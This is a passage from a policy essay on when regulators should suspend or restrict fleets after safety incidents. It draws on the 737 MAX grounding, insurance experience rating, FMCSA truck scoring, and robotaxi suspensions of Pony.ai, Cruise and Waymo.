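FAA (2022), the agency's own account of the case, describes a quick first response. FAA staff carried out a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November and two days later issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to deal with the unwanted movement. Staff were reassured that another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could cope, even though one of the two crews known to have met the fault on that aircraft had crashed.

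In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected the software, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life, assuming 4,800 aircraft and 30 years of flying. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives these figures. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared a correction, which the agency expected by July 2019.

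The estimate had some influence. In written answers printed by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020), the FAA explained that staff had presented the analysis to a review board three times and used it to draw up a schedule for the correction, which an FAA manager and Boeing's chief project engineer discussed and signed on 13 February 2019. The agency stressed that it had ordered interim steps and decided to require a design change before the analysis was complete, and that the estimate was only one of its decision-making tools.

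No level of estimated risk obliged the FAA to ground the aircraft, though. The draft handbook still describes its levels as guidelines that "are not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action". The estimate also did not have to reach the person in charge. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details. He replied "Yes, we did" when they suggested that the agency had decided the changes could wait.

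A trigger might not have grounded the aircraft either, depending on its threshold. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that an FAA analysis done between the crashes estimated the risk at 2.68 fatalities per million flight hours. Even if this figure is the risk to each person on board, it is about a quarter of the level at which the draft handbook rules out passenger flights.

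A trigger based on deaths expected before the correction would probably have given a different answer. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. For the fleet of 387 aircraft in March 2019, waiting seven months for the correction meant about a 2 percent chance of another crash, or four to five expected deaths. The draft handbook's level for preventing a second catastrophe is one expected death. The calculation is rough, and the FAA was working from an older edition of the handbook, but it suggests that a binding limit of this kind would have required either a grounding or a much faster correction.

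The estimate was also less certain than it looked. The FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If one in ten would fail, the expected number of crashes was about 150 instead of 15. The committee's staff thought the assumption far too optimistic. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and the staff found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended changes that would add measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, to the FAA's single estimates. For the MAX, a range of 15 to 150 crashes would have been more informative than either number alone.

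On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The chance of a second crash within 132 days of the first was about 1 percent if one pilot in 100 failed, and about 11 percent if one in ten did. If the same fault caused both crashes, the second was strong evidence against the FAA's assumption.

But the FAA did not yet know the cause. On 12 March, after regulators in China, Britain, Australia and elsewhere had grounded the aircraft, the FAA's acting head said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding". The next day, satellite tracking data and wreckage from the crash site linked the two accidents, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

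Individual FAA engineers in Seattle had wanted to act sooner and recommended grounding the MAX while the investigation continued, according to a later inspector general's report described in an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat (2023). One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another crash was more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allowed. An official said the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. That is roughly 0.5 percent per day of waiting, about 40 times the rate implied by the December estimate.

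AVweb reported that FAA officials told the inspector general they had wanted more detailed data before deciding. They had some reason for caution, because a mistaken grounding would have been expensive. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT. But most passengers would have moved to airliners without the fault, so the FAA had little reason to fear that grounding would lead to deaths. It could also have grounded the fleet for a few days while it examined the data, and lifted the order if the crashes proved unrelated.

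HSToday reported that the inspector general found the FAA's steps after the accidents were consistent with its own process for assessing risk. That process allowed the agency to keep the aircraft flying, because it left the decision to FAA managers at every level of risk. Before the first handbook gave officials a number to consider, such decisions about airliners had rested mainly on engineering judgement, according to a draft FAA policy statement.

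Choosing the inputs also requires judgement. When the inspector general later examined a problem with the MAX's engines, accident investigators complained that the FAA's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement" and might not be cautious enough, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. A trigger would not solve this problem, because an official who wanted to avoid a grounding could choose a favourable assumption about pilots, just as a robotaxi regulator could choose a favourable K.

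A workable trigger would therefore require the regulator to respond, but not necessarily to suspend. Once the probability passes the threshold under any assumption in the published range, the regulator would have a few days to either suspend the fleet or publish its reasons for not doing so, signed by a named senior official. In December 2018, this rule would have required a senior FAA official to explain publicly why the fleet should keep flying.

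### When to act without waiting for the estimate

An incident rate is a poor guide when the regulator knows something more important than the count, such as that an identified fault will repeat. Suppose a robotaxi drives through a lowered railway barrier, and engineers reproduce the failure in half of their simulations. If the fleet meets 200 lowered barriers a month, the regulator should expect about 100 repetitions a month, even if the fleet has had only one incident. Similarly, after the MAX's first crash, investigators knew that a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS, and every aircraft had the same software.

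To suspend on this ground, the regulator should have to show that the failure is reproducible, that the situation will probably recur before a correction is ready, and that the result could be serious. If the company can avoid the situation, for example by keeping its cars away from railway crossings, the regulator does not need to stop the whole fleet.

Concealment is another reason to bypass the estimate. Suppose the police independently report about a quarter of incidents to the regulator, and one of their reports describes a crash that the company left out. The best guess is that the company omitted about four incidents. Adding them to the six known incidents would raise the probability that the fleet's true rate exceeds 4 from 24 to 68 percent. The company may also have hidden the worst incidents or misstated its mileage, and the regulator can't correct for either. The regulator therefore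 has good reason to halt the fleet until it can check the records. The same doesn't apply to an honest mistake that the company reports itself, because suspending the fleet for it would discourage companies from reporting their mistakes.

The last case is potential catastrophe, such as a security flaw that would let an attacker control every car at once. The regulator should act early because, under the decision rule, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent if wrongly continuing would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly suspending. No incident record can show that a probability is that low, so the regulator has to decide from the engineering evidence.

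Critics can fairly object that these exceptions would apply so often that the regulator would rarely follow the rule. Almost every crash has an identifiable cause, and almost every software fault will repeat. Large companies make reporting errors that, after a bad accident, look like concealment. An official can imagine a catastrophe involving nearly any fleet. If the regulator can always find an exception, companies can predict suspensions no better than before, and the regulator only appears to base its decisions on the calculation.

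The FAA's experience gives this objection some weight. Its process lets managers bypass steps in unusual circumstances, and the agency defends this flexibility by saying it ensures that safety, rather than rigid procedure, "drives the agency's actions." In the MAX case, managers used their discretion to keep the aircraft flying. Officials can use exceptions to give in to pressure, whether from an industry to avoid acting or from the public to act too soon.

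Removing the exceptions would be worse, since a regulator would then have to wait for a known fault to injure several more people before it could suspend the system. The regulator can limit the exceptions instead. A suspension under an exception could expire after 30 days unless the regulator confirms the fault, the concealment or the danger with evidence that the company has had a chance to challenge. The rules could also require the same written finding when the regulator leaves a fleet running with an estimate above the threshold as when it suspends one with an estimate below it.

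Even with these limits, exceptions may account for most suspensions, because serious accidents attract investigators who often find a cause. The numerical rule would mainly decide cases where a fleet has too many incidents and nobody yet knows why. The regulator should publish how often it relies on each exception. The critics will have been right if the regulator almost never suspends a fleet on the estimate and outside reviewers find that it is often wrong about the faults it claims to have found.

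## Grading the sanction and setting the terms of return

Insurers can change a price by any amount, so they can grade their response to a poor record more finely than a regulator that can only suspend a fleet or leave it alone. Under experience rating, a slightly worrying record leads to a slightly higher premium.

### How insurers grade their response

In American workers' compensation, the adjustment takes the form of an experience modification factor, or mod. The insurer multiplies the employer's ordinary premium by the mod, so a $100,000 premium becomes $75,000 at a mod of 0.75 and $125,000 at 1.25. NCCI calculates it by comparing the employer's losses, usually over three years, with those expected from a similar employer of the same size:

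mod = (Aₚ + W × Aₑ + (1 − W) × Eₑ + B) / (E + B)

Aₚ and Aₑ are the primary and excess parts of the employer's actual losses, Eₚ and Eₑ are the same parts of its expected losses, and E is the expected total. W is the weight given to excess losses. B, the ballast, is a sum that keeps the mod from straying far from 1. Some rearranging turns this into a credibility formula:

mod = 1 + Z × (Aₚ − Eₚ) / E + W × Z × (Aₑ − Eₑ) / E, where Z = E / (E + B)

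The ballast serves the same purpose as the credibility constant K, but NCCI raises it for larger employers. In NCCI's worked example, expected losses (E) are $176,190, the ballast (B) is $47,400 and the excess-loss weighting (W) is 0.14, so primary losses get a weight of 79 percent and excess losses 11 percent. The employer's primary losses were $12,412 above expectation, which adds 5.6 percent to the premium. Its excess losses were $88,033 below expectation, which subtracts 5.5 percent, so the mod is 1.00.

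The plan reacts slowly. A mod that takes effect in January 2021 uses policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019, so an accident in early 2020 doesn't affect the mod until 2022. A safety regulator would have to recalculate every month or quarter.

Car insurers in many countries use a cruder scheme, the bonus-malus scale. In France every driver starts with a coefficient of 1, and the insurer multiplies the basic premium by this coefficient. For most cars, each year without an at-fault accident multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, and each at-fault accident multiplies it by 1.25. The coefficient can't go below 0.50 or above 3.50. A driver with three clean years has a coefficient of about 0.86, and one accident then raises it to 1.07. It takes five clean years to undo that increase. In the long run, the coefficient falls for drivers who cause fewer than about one accident every five years.

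Anyone can calculate a French coefficient by hand, which helps in a dispute. But the scale doesn't account for mileage, so two commuters with the same accident history get the same coefficient even if one drives three times as far. A regulator that copied it would have to reward accident-free miles instead of accident-free years.

### A ladder of sanctions

A mild restriction is a regulator's equivalent of a small price rise. California's limits on fleet size, hours and areas already provide the intermediate steps, and a regulator could attach a probability threshold to each. The table does this with illustrative thresholds for the running example, in which the class averages 2 incidents per million miles, the limit is 4, and K is 2 million miles.

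| Response | Probability that the true rate exceeds 4 | Incidents needed in 1 million miles | Incidents needed in 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports and a written explanation of each incident | 10% | 5 | 36 |
| No new vehicles, and limits on areas, hours or conditions | 20% | 6 | 39 |
| Suspension | 50% | 9 | 45 |

The fleet with 6 incidents in its first million miles has a probability of 24 percent. It would face restrictions but keep operating.

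Each threshold comes from applying the previous section's rule, 1/(1 + R), to one step at a time. R is now the extra harm the step prevents if the fleet is dangerous, divided by the extra loss it causes if the fleet is acceptable. Suppose that, in some common unit, extra reporting prevents 9 units of harm and causes 1 unit of loss, restriction prevents a further 20 and causes a further 5, and suspension prevents a further 30 and causes a further 30. The ratios are 9, 4 and 1, so the thresholds are 10, 20 and 50 percent. If suspension were the only option, it would prevent 59 units of harm and cause 36 units of loss, and the regulator should suspend at 38 percent. Having milder measures available raises the suspension threshold from 38 to 50 percent because a restricted fleet already does less harm.

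The probability that a fleet's true incident rate exceeds the limit doesn't measure how far over the limit it is. Fleets with 60 and 100 incidents in ten million miles both have at least a 98 percent chance of exceeding the limit of 4 per million miles, but their estimated rates are 5.33 and 8.67. The regulator can separate them by also checking a higher limit. The chance that the true rate exceeds 6 is about 16 percent for the first fleet and over 99 percent for the second. The regulator might let the first keep running under restrictions, with a deadline for improvement, and stop the second at once.

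Permanent revocation should not be triggered by a probability that the fleet is too dangerous, because even a 99 percent chance that it is too dangerous now is little evidence of whether the company can repair it. Revocation makes sense for a company that has failed to correct a fault after repeated chances or has hidden incidents.

Restrictions work best when they remove the driving in which the incidents happen, but a short record makes it easy to choose the wrong restriction. Suppose four of the six incidents happened at night, when the fleet drives 30 percent of its miles. If night driving were no more dangerous than day driving, the chance of at least four happening at night would still be 7 percent. An official who tried ten unrelated ways of dividing the record, each with those odds, would have about an even chance of finding at least one pattern this strong. The regulator should look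 for a cause, such as poor detection of unlit objects, before it bans night driving. If it finds none, a cap on total mileage is safer, since halving the miles halves the expected incidents whatever the cause.

### Scoring truck companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American truck and bus companies, already uses small counts to choose among graded responses. Since December 2010, it has used its Safety Measurement System to convert roadside violations and crashes into percentiles in several categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. A company whose percentile reaches a threshold can receive a warning letter, extra inspections or an investigation. For vehicle maintenance, the threshold for general carriers is 80 percent.

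The scores are informative. FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023) reports that flagged companies, as a group, had a crash rate 61 percent higher than unflagged ones. Companies that met the stricter "high risk" criteria had a crash rate 178 percent above the national average. But these are group averages, and many flagged companies may be no worse than their peers. That matters more when the consequence is a suspension than when it is a letter or a visit.

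FMCSA handles sparse records by requiring a minimum amount of data and by comparing companies that have similar numbers of inspections or crashes. Because the groups have fixed cutoffs, a company's percentile can jump when it moves into a new group, even if its safety hasn't changed.

Congress ordered an outside review in 2015. The result was the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), which judged the system defensible but recommended that FMCSA develop a model based on item response theory and adopt it if it performed well. Psychologists devised this theory for marking exams, where a pupil's unseen ability affects the answer to every question. For trucks, the unseen quantity is a company's safety, θ, and each type of violation acts as a question. A standard form of the model is

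probability of violation = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ + b)))

where b reflects how common that violation is and a reflects how closely it is tied to safety. With this sign, a larger θ means a less safe company whenever a is positive. Such models usually assume that θ follows a bell curve across companies, which pulls thin records towards the average, much as credibility weighting does.

FMCSA built the model, tested it on its inspection data, and rejected it. The agency found the model heavily biased towards picking small companies with few inspections and little driving. In the unsafe-driving category, the model did not adjust for mileage or fleet size, and the companies it picked had much lower crash rates than those the existing system picked. A company could not calculate its own result or see how to improve it, and each run took four weeks instead of two days.

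The bias is surprising because the model should pull thin records towards the average. One possible reason is that a single bad inspection can produce many violations. A model that treats them as independent will overstate how much is known about a company inspected only once or twice, just as counting 30 stranded cars as 30 incidents exaggerates the evidence from one power cut. When FMCSA gave the new model the same minimum-data rules as the old system, the two produced similar results.

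The credibility calculation avoids most of these objections. The formula includes exposure, and a company can check in a minute that 4 + 6 incidents over 2 + 1 million miles gives an estimate of 3.33 incidents per million miles. It can also work out how much another million miles without an incident would lower that estimate. But the estimate still depends on the regulator's figures for the class, which is another reason to publish them in advance.

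FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) announced that the agency would repair the old system instead. The agency is merging hundreds of violation codes into 116 groups, because its analysis showed that finding a safety problem matters more than how many ways an inspector recorded it. It is also replacing severity weights of 1 to 10 with weights of 1 or 2, and percentiles will change smoothly as a company's record grows. In the agency's test, companies flagged under the new rules had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, about 10 percent more than companies flagged under the old rules. The national rate was 5.00. FleetOwner's *Trucking rulemakings to watch in 2026* still described the overhaul as upcoming.

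Robotaxi regulators should not copy FMCSA's percentiles. Coach operators asked FMCSA to compare them only with each other, and FMCSA refused because 1,963 companies out of 764,117 were too few for stable comparisons. Among five robotaxi fleets, one will always rank worst, however safe they all are. A limit on the incident rate itself avoids this problem.

Truck companies also complain about errors in the underlying data, which matter more as more sanctions depend on that data. FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026) reports that when a company asks a state to correct its record, the state must now meet deadlines and explain any refusal in detail. A robotaxi company should have the same right before an incident leads to a more severe sanction.

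### When shrinkage hides small poor performers

The National Academies drew a parallel between assessing medical care and assessing truck safety, and the best-known dispute about shrinkage concerns hospitals. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, publishes hospital death rates. A hospital that treats 20 heart-attack patients a year may have two deaths or five by chance, so Medicare's Hospital Compare website used a model that pulled each hospital's rate towards the national average, most strongly for hospitals with few patients.

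In 2010 the physician Jeffrey Silber and colleagues tested that model on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They found that it significantly understated death rates at hospitals with few such patients. These hospitals tend to have worse results, perhaps because their staff get less practice, but their small numbers led the model to pull their estimated death rates towards an average dominated by larger hospitals.

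The same could happen with robotaxis if new, small operators are more dangerous than established ones. Suppose small operators average 3.5 incidents per million miles, the whole class averages 2, and K is 2 million miles. A small fleet with 4 incidents in its first million miles gets an estimate of 2.67 if the regulator uses the class average and 3.67 if it uses the small-operator average.

Silber and colleagues proposed that Medicare keep shrinkage but add patient volume to the model, so that it would pull estimates for small hospitals towards what is typical of small hospitals. This corrects the bias but puts a careful newcomer at a disadvantage. A small fleet with only one incident in its first million miles would have its estimate raised from 1.67 to 2.67 because of other small companies' crashes. The regulator should therefore make the adjustment only if data show that small operators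 are worse, and should give size less weight as a fleet's own record grows.

Raw rates would serve the public no better. Among fleets with a true rate of 2 incidents per million miles, 37 percent would have no incidents after half a million miles, while 8 percent would look at least three times as dangerous as they are, so small operators would fill both the top and bottom of any ranking.

The word "average" is also part of the problem in the hospital case. A fleet that has never driven gets the class average as its estimate. If a regulator publishes only that figure, or a label based on it, readers will take it as evidence that the fleet is about as safe as others in its class, even though the fleet has no driving record.

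### Earning a way back

A fleet's operator needs to know when restrictions will be lifted. The natural condition is that the probability of exceeding the limit falls below a set level, here 5 percent. This level is deliberately well below the thresholds for imposing sanctions. If the regulator lifted restrictions as soon as the probability dropped below 20 percent, the lowest of those thresholds, a single incident could bring them straight back. If a fleet is released at 5 percent and has another incident the next day, its probability rises to about 9 percent, which is still too low to trigger a sanction.

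For the fleet with 6 incidents in its first million miles, the posterior distribution is equivalent to 10 incidents in 3 million miles. After n more million miles without an incident, the probability that the true rate exceeds 4 equals the Poisson probability of at most 9 incidents when the expected number is 4 × (3 + n). This falls to 5 percent when the expected number reaches 15.7, so

n = 15.7 / 4 − 3 ≈ 0.93 million miles

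The regulator should keep the 5 percent condition and increase the required distance with each new incident, rather than require an incident-free run. A fleet whose true rate is the class average of 2 incidents per million miles has only a 16 percent chance of driving 0.93 million miles without one.

| New incidents while under restriction | Million miles needed to fall below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
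| 1 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.86 |

Under this rule, a fleet with a true rate of 2 would need about 2.4 million miles on average. If the regulator's assumptions about the class are right, about one in twenty of the fleets it releases will still be above the limit.

A suspended fleet drives no miles, so it can't meet a requirement for clean miles by waiting. A fleet suspended after 9 incidents in a million miles needs another 1.86 million clean miles, and a year in the depot doesn't reduce that number. Rules based on time can hide the fact that waiting adds no evidence. Under FMCSA's new method, a truck company with no violations in the past 12 months gets no percentile in most categories. The Truck Safety Coalition and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that some companies have no recent violations because nobody has inspected them. FMCSA replied that it audits new companies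 and steers inspectors towards those with little recent history.

Supervised driving lets a suspended fleet gather evidence at less risk to the public. At the estimated rate of 3.33 incidents per million miles, we would expect the fleet with six incidents to have about three more over 0.93 million driverless miles. A safety driver would prevent some of them, so a clean supervised mile is weaker evidence than a clean driverless one. If safety drivers prevent three incidents in four, the fleet needs 3.7 million clean supervised miles to match 0.93 million clean driverless miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about a year to cover that distance instead of three months.

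If the company records every takeover, engineers can simulate what the car would have done had the safety driver not stepped in, and the regulator can count each simulated crash as an incident. This method is faster because every supervised mile then counts in full. The result is only as accurate as the simulation, so someone other than the company should check a sample of the takeovers.

Permission to drive should then return in stages, because miles driven in easy conditions are weak evidence of safety in hard ones. A fleet might first carry passengers by day on slow streets, where a failure is likely to do less harm. It might then resume carrying them at night or on fast roads after building a record in those conditions under supervision.

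A proven repair can count for more than any of this mileage. If it lets the regulator drop four of the six incidents, the probability of exceeding the limit falls from 24 to 2 percent, and the fleet can return without driving its 0.93 million miles. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to look for the causes of incidents.

### Safer, or just quieter

An employer can lower its mod by preventing injuries or by keeping them off the record. In NCCI's worked example, one more $10,000 injury would raise the mod by about 0.045, adding roughly $3,700 a year to an annual premium of $82,425. The injury stays in the calculation for three years, so reporting it costs about $11,000, which could tempt the employer to quietly pay the $10,000 instead. If the injury needed only medical care, the plan's 70 percent discount cuts the cost of reporting to about $3,300, and the employer does better to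 report it.

French drivers face a similar choice, which actuaries call hunger for bonus. For a driver with a coefficient of 0.80 and a basic premium of €600, an at-fault accident adds about €1,260 in premiums over the following years, even without another accident, so the driver has a reason to settle privately if that costs less.

Claim counts alone can't show whether experience rating makes workplaces safer, because both prevention and concealment lower them. Deaths are much harder to hide. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that American job deaths would be as much as a third higher without the safety incentives of workers' compensation. That estimate covers the whole insurance system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of experience rating. A 2007 review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and stronger evidence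 that actual citations and penalties do.

There is also good evidence that many injuries go unreported. In a Canadian survey that Harry Shannon and Graham Lowe published in 2002, 40 percent of workers with injuries that qualified for compensation (57 of 143) had not filed a claim. Workers have their own reasons for not filing, so employers are not responsible for all of the missing claims.

In a 2008 study of 38 construction contractors by Tahira Probst and colleagues, those with a poor safety climate left 81 percent of eligible injuries out of their official logs, and those with a good one left out 47 percent. A poor safety climate meant that workers thought safety had a low priority. At these rates, a contractor with a poor climate and ten injuries would report about two, while one with a good climate and six injuries would report about three, so the more dangerous company would look safer.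 Credibility weighting can't correct this, because it assumes that the count is complete.

Robotaxis record their own crashes, which makes concealment harder to excuse but not impossible. A fine deters it only if it outweighs the benefit. Let C be what one more reported incident costs the company and q the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden one. A discovered incident brings the fine F and still counts on the record, so hiding it costs q × (F + C) on average, and reporting it costs C. The company gains nothing by hiding if

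F > C × (1 − q) / q

If a suspension would cost a company $10 million and one more incident raises the chance of suspension by 10 percentage points, C is $1 million. If the regulator discovers a quarter of hidden incidents, the fine has to exceed $3 million. At NHTSA's maximum of $27,874 a day, a fine would take 108 days to reach that amount. Raising the discovery rate to one half lowers the necessary fine to $1 million, so better detection can substitute for very large penalties. A ladder of sanctions with small steps also helps, because each incident then costs the company less.

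Detection depends on sources outside the company's control, such as police reports, insurance claims, ambulance records and complaints. FMCSA expanded the categories in its online complaint centre, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA’s New Complaint Platform Makes It Easier to Report Trucking Safety Concerns* (2026). Complaints measure incident rates poorly because well-known companies attract more of them, but each one can be checked against the company's log.

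Two overlapping lists can also be used to estimate how many crashes are missing from both. If a company reports 40 crashes, the police record 20 involving its cars, and 16 appear on both lists, the company has reported 80 percent of the crashes the police know about. If it reported the same share of the rest, the true total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two lists contain 44 different crashes, so about six appear on neither. The real number is probably higher, because serious crashes are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the company's reporting look more complete than it is.

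Auditors should check reported mileage as carefully as crash counts. FMCSA's new method credits up to 250,000 miles per vehicle a year, up from 200,000, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned the agency that this could lead companies to overstate their mileage. For a robotaxi fleet, an auditor could compare reported miles with odometers, charging records and trip receipts.

A company could also try to escape its record by moving the fleet to a new owner or subsidiary. In workers' compensation, a business's past losses generally pass to whoever buys it. NCCI also combines the records of businesses under the same majority ownership, reasoning that the owner is responsible for safety in all of them. For robotaxis, the record should follow the driving software as well as the owner, because a new company running the same software on the same streets inherits most of the risk.

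## Testing the method on autonomous-vehicle suspensions

Regulators have rarely stopped a robotaxi company, so there are few real decisions to test the method on. The California DMV halted Pony.ai's driverless tests in 2021, suspended Cruise in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. Tesla's robotaxis in Texas are a useful fourth case because their crash count looked high but their mileage was uncertain.

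The DMV did not publish a calculated rate for any of these decisions, so the probabilities below are reconstructions. Those for crashes are based on a class average of 5.6 reportable crashes per million miles, the rate in Jang's Waymo data, and a limit of twice that. If true rates vary as much around their average as in the running example, K is about 0.7 million miles. (Jang's printed weights imply a far larger K, but probably only because of missing mileage.) Each result also has a range, calculated by varying K from 0.2 million miles, if companies differ a great deal, to 1.4 million, if they are fairly alike. The thresholds are the illustrative ones from the ladder of sanctions: closer reporting at a 10 percent probability of exceeding the limit, restrictions at 20 percent, suspension at 50 percent and release below 5 percent.

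### Pony.ai: one crash in very few miles

In May 2021, Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer with operations in China and California, received a California permit to test without a driver. On 28 October, one of its cars hit a road divider and a street sign in Fremont. The crash injured nobody and involved no other vehicle. The DMV suspended the permit three weeks later.

Pony.ai's driverless fleet was tiny. Even ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would have covered only about 160,000 miles by the time of the crash, and a test fleet probably drove much less. Pony.ai drove about 300,000 miles with safety drivers that year, but those miles belong in a separate record.

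| Driverless miles before the crash | Observed rate per million miles | Estimated rate | Probability of exceeding the limit | Range for other values of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.9 | 9% | 2–38% |
| 160,000 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 3% | 1–11% |

The probability is 4 percent before any driving, so the crash adds little to it and may even leave it lower. No K in the range brings the probability to 50 percent. The class average comes from 2025 and 2026, when companies no longer had to report some minor crashes. The average would probably have been higher under the broader rules of 2021, which would make a single crash even weaker evidence.

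The DMV's decision was still reasonable. Stopping a few test cars that carry no paying passengers does the public almost no harm. If wrongly letting them continue is 12 times as bad as wrongly stopping them, the threshold for suspension drops to about 8 percent, and one crash in 10,000 miles is just enough to pass it. The DMV also let Pony.ai keep testing with safety drivers, so the company could still gather evidence.

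Engineers then traced the crash to a diagnostic check that could wrongly detect a fault and shut down the driving software while the car was moving, and Pony.ai recalled three cars in March 2022. The regulator learned far more about the risk of another crash from this explanation than it could have from dividing one incident by an uncertain mileage. In May 2022 the DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, this time because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' driving records.

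### Cruise: half a fleet, then none

In August 2023 another California agency, the Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency. At the DMV's request, Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

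This response matches the middle step of the ladder, though the DMV had no usable rate on which to base it. San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its crews' way, but the log covered both Cruise and Waymo, and nobody had counted how often the cars encountered fire engines. Limiting the number of cars was a sensible choice given that there was neither a usable rate nor an agreed cause.

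On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. By then, Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver.

The October crash belongs in a separate calculation for serious injuries. Suppose similar fleets average 0.1 serious-injury crashes per million miles and the limit is 0.2, close to the human rate in the cities where Waymo publishes comparisons. With the same relative spread as before, K is 40 million miles. One serious-injury crash in 5 million miles then raises the probability that the fleet's true rate exceeds the limit from 4 percent to about 5.5 percent. For values of K between 10 and 80 million miles, that probability is between 1 and 20 percent. If the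 regulator also counted a June 2022 crash that injured two people, the probability would be 12 percent, or at most 42 percent if K were 10 million miles.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date, though some accounts describe the permits as revoked. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. The DMV's main reasons were that the vehicles' performance showed they were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video its officials saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had played the full video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators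 a false report about the crash.

The fault was a weaker reason for a complete halt than the injury might suggest. In its recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The crash is evidence for the higher frequency, because a fault that causes one crash per 10 million miles has a 39 percent chance of causing one within the first 5 million, compared with 5 percent for a fault that causes one per 100 million. At the higher frequency, this fault alone would account for half the limit of 0.2. But if the fleet drove a million miles a month, the chance of a repeat in the month before Cruise corrected the software was at most 10 percent.

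That might have justified tighter restrictions, such as requiring a car to stay where it was after any collision until a person had checked it. Concealment was the stronger reason to stop the fleet, because the DMV depended on Cruise for footage, mileage and crash reports. If Cruise had described the dragging plainly on 3 October, it might have kept a restricted service running. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the DMV had reinstated the driverless permits.

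### Waymo: a good crash record and a recurring fault

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, 13 of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June. Six drove past signs closing a ramp in Phoenix. Seven drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area, because the software either did not recognise the work zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

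Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that these entries caused no collisions or injuries. They were still alarming. In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple said their car sped through a work zone with police following.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes | What followed |
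|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo made another software change on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November |

The recall was a software update that helped the cars recognise work zones, made avoiding them a higher priority, and slowed a car that might already be inside one, according to an amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July. Waymo resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of public freeway rides on 29 July.

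The autumn counts come from the federal documents for a second recall, which Rivers (2026) summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo meant its change of 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the same documents, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three more cars entered closed lanes three days after the change.

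The DMV's order followed two incidents in particular. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department's spokesperson told reporters that Waymo's driverless freeway service was an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

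The dates do not quite agree. KQED reported on 17 November that the Burlingame incident happened the previous week, which fits the three cars of 9 November better than a date of 5 November. There may have been two groups of three cars, or one group with a wrong date. The three cars of 9 November are evidence that the latest software change failed, but the Burlingame cars are not if they entered on the 5th, because that was before the change.

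### Why 270 million miles do not answer the DMV

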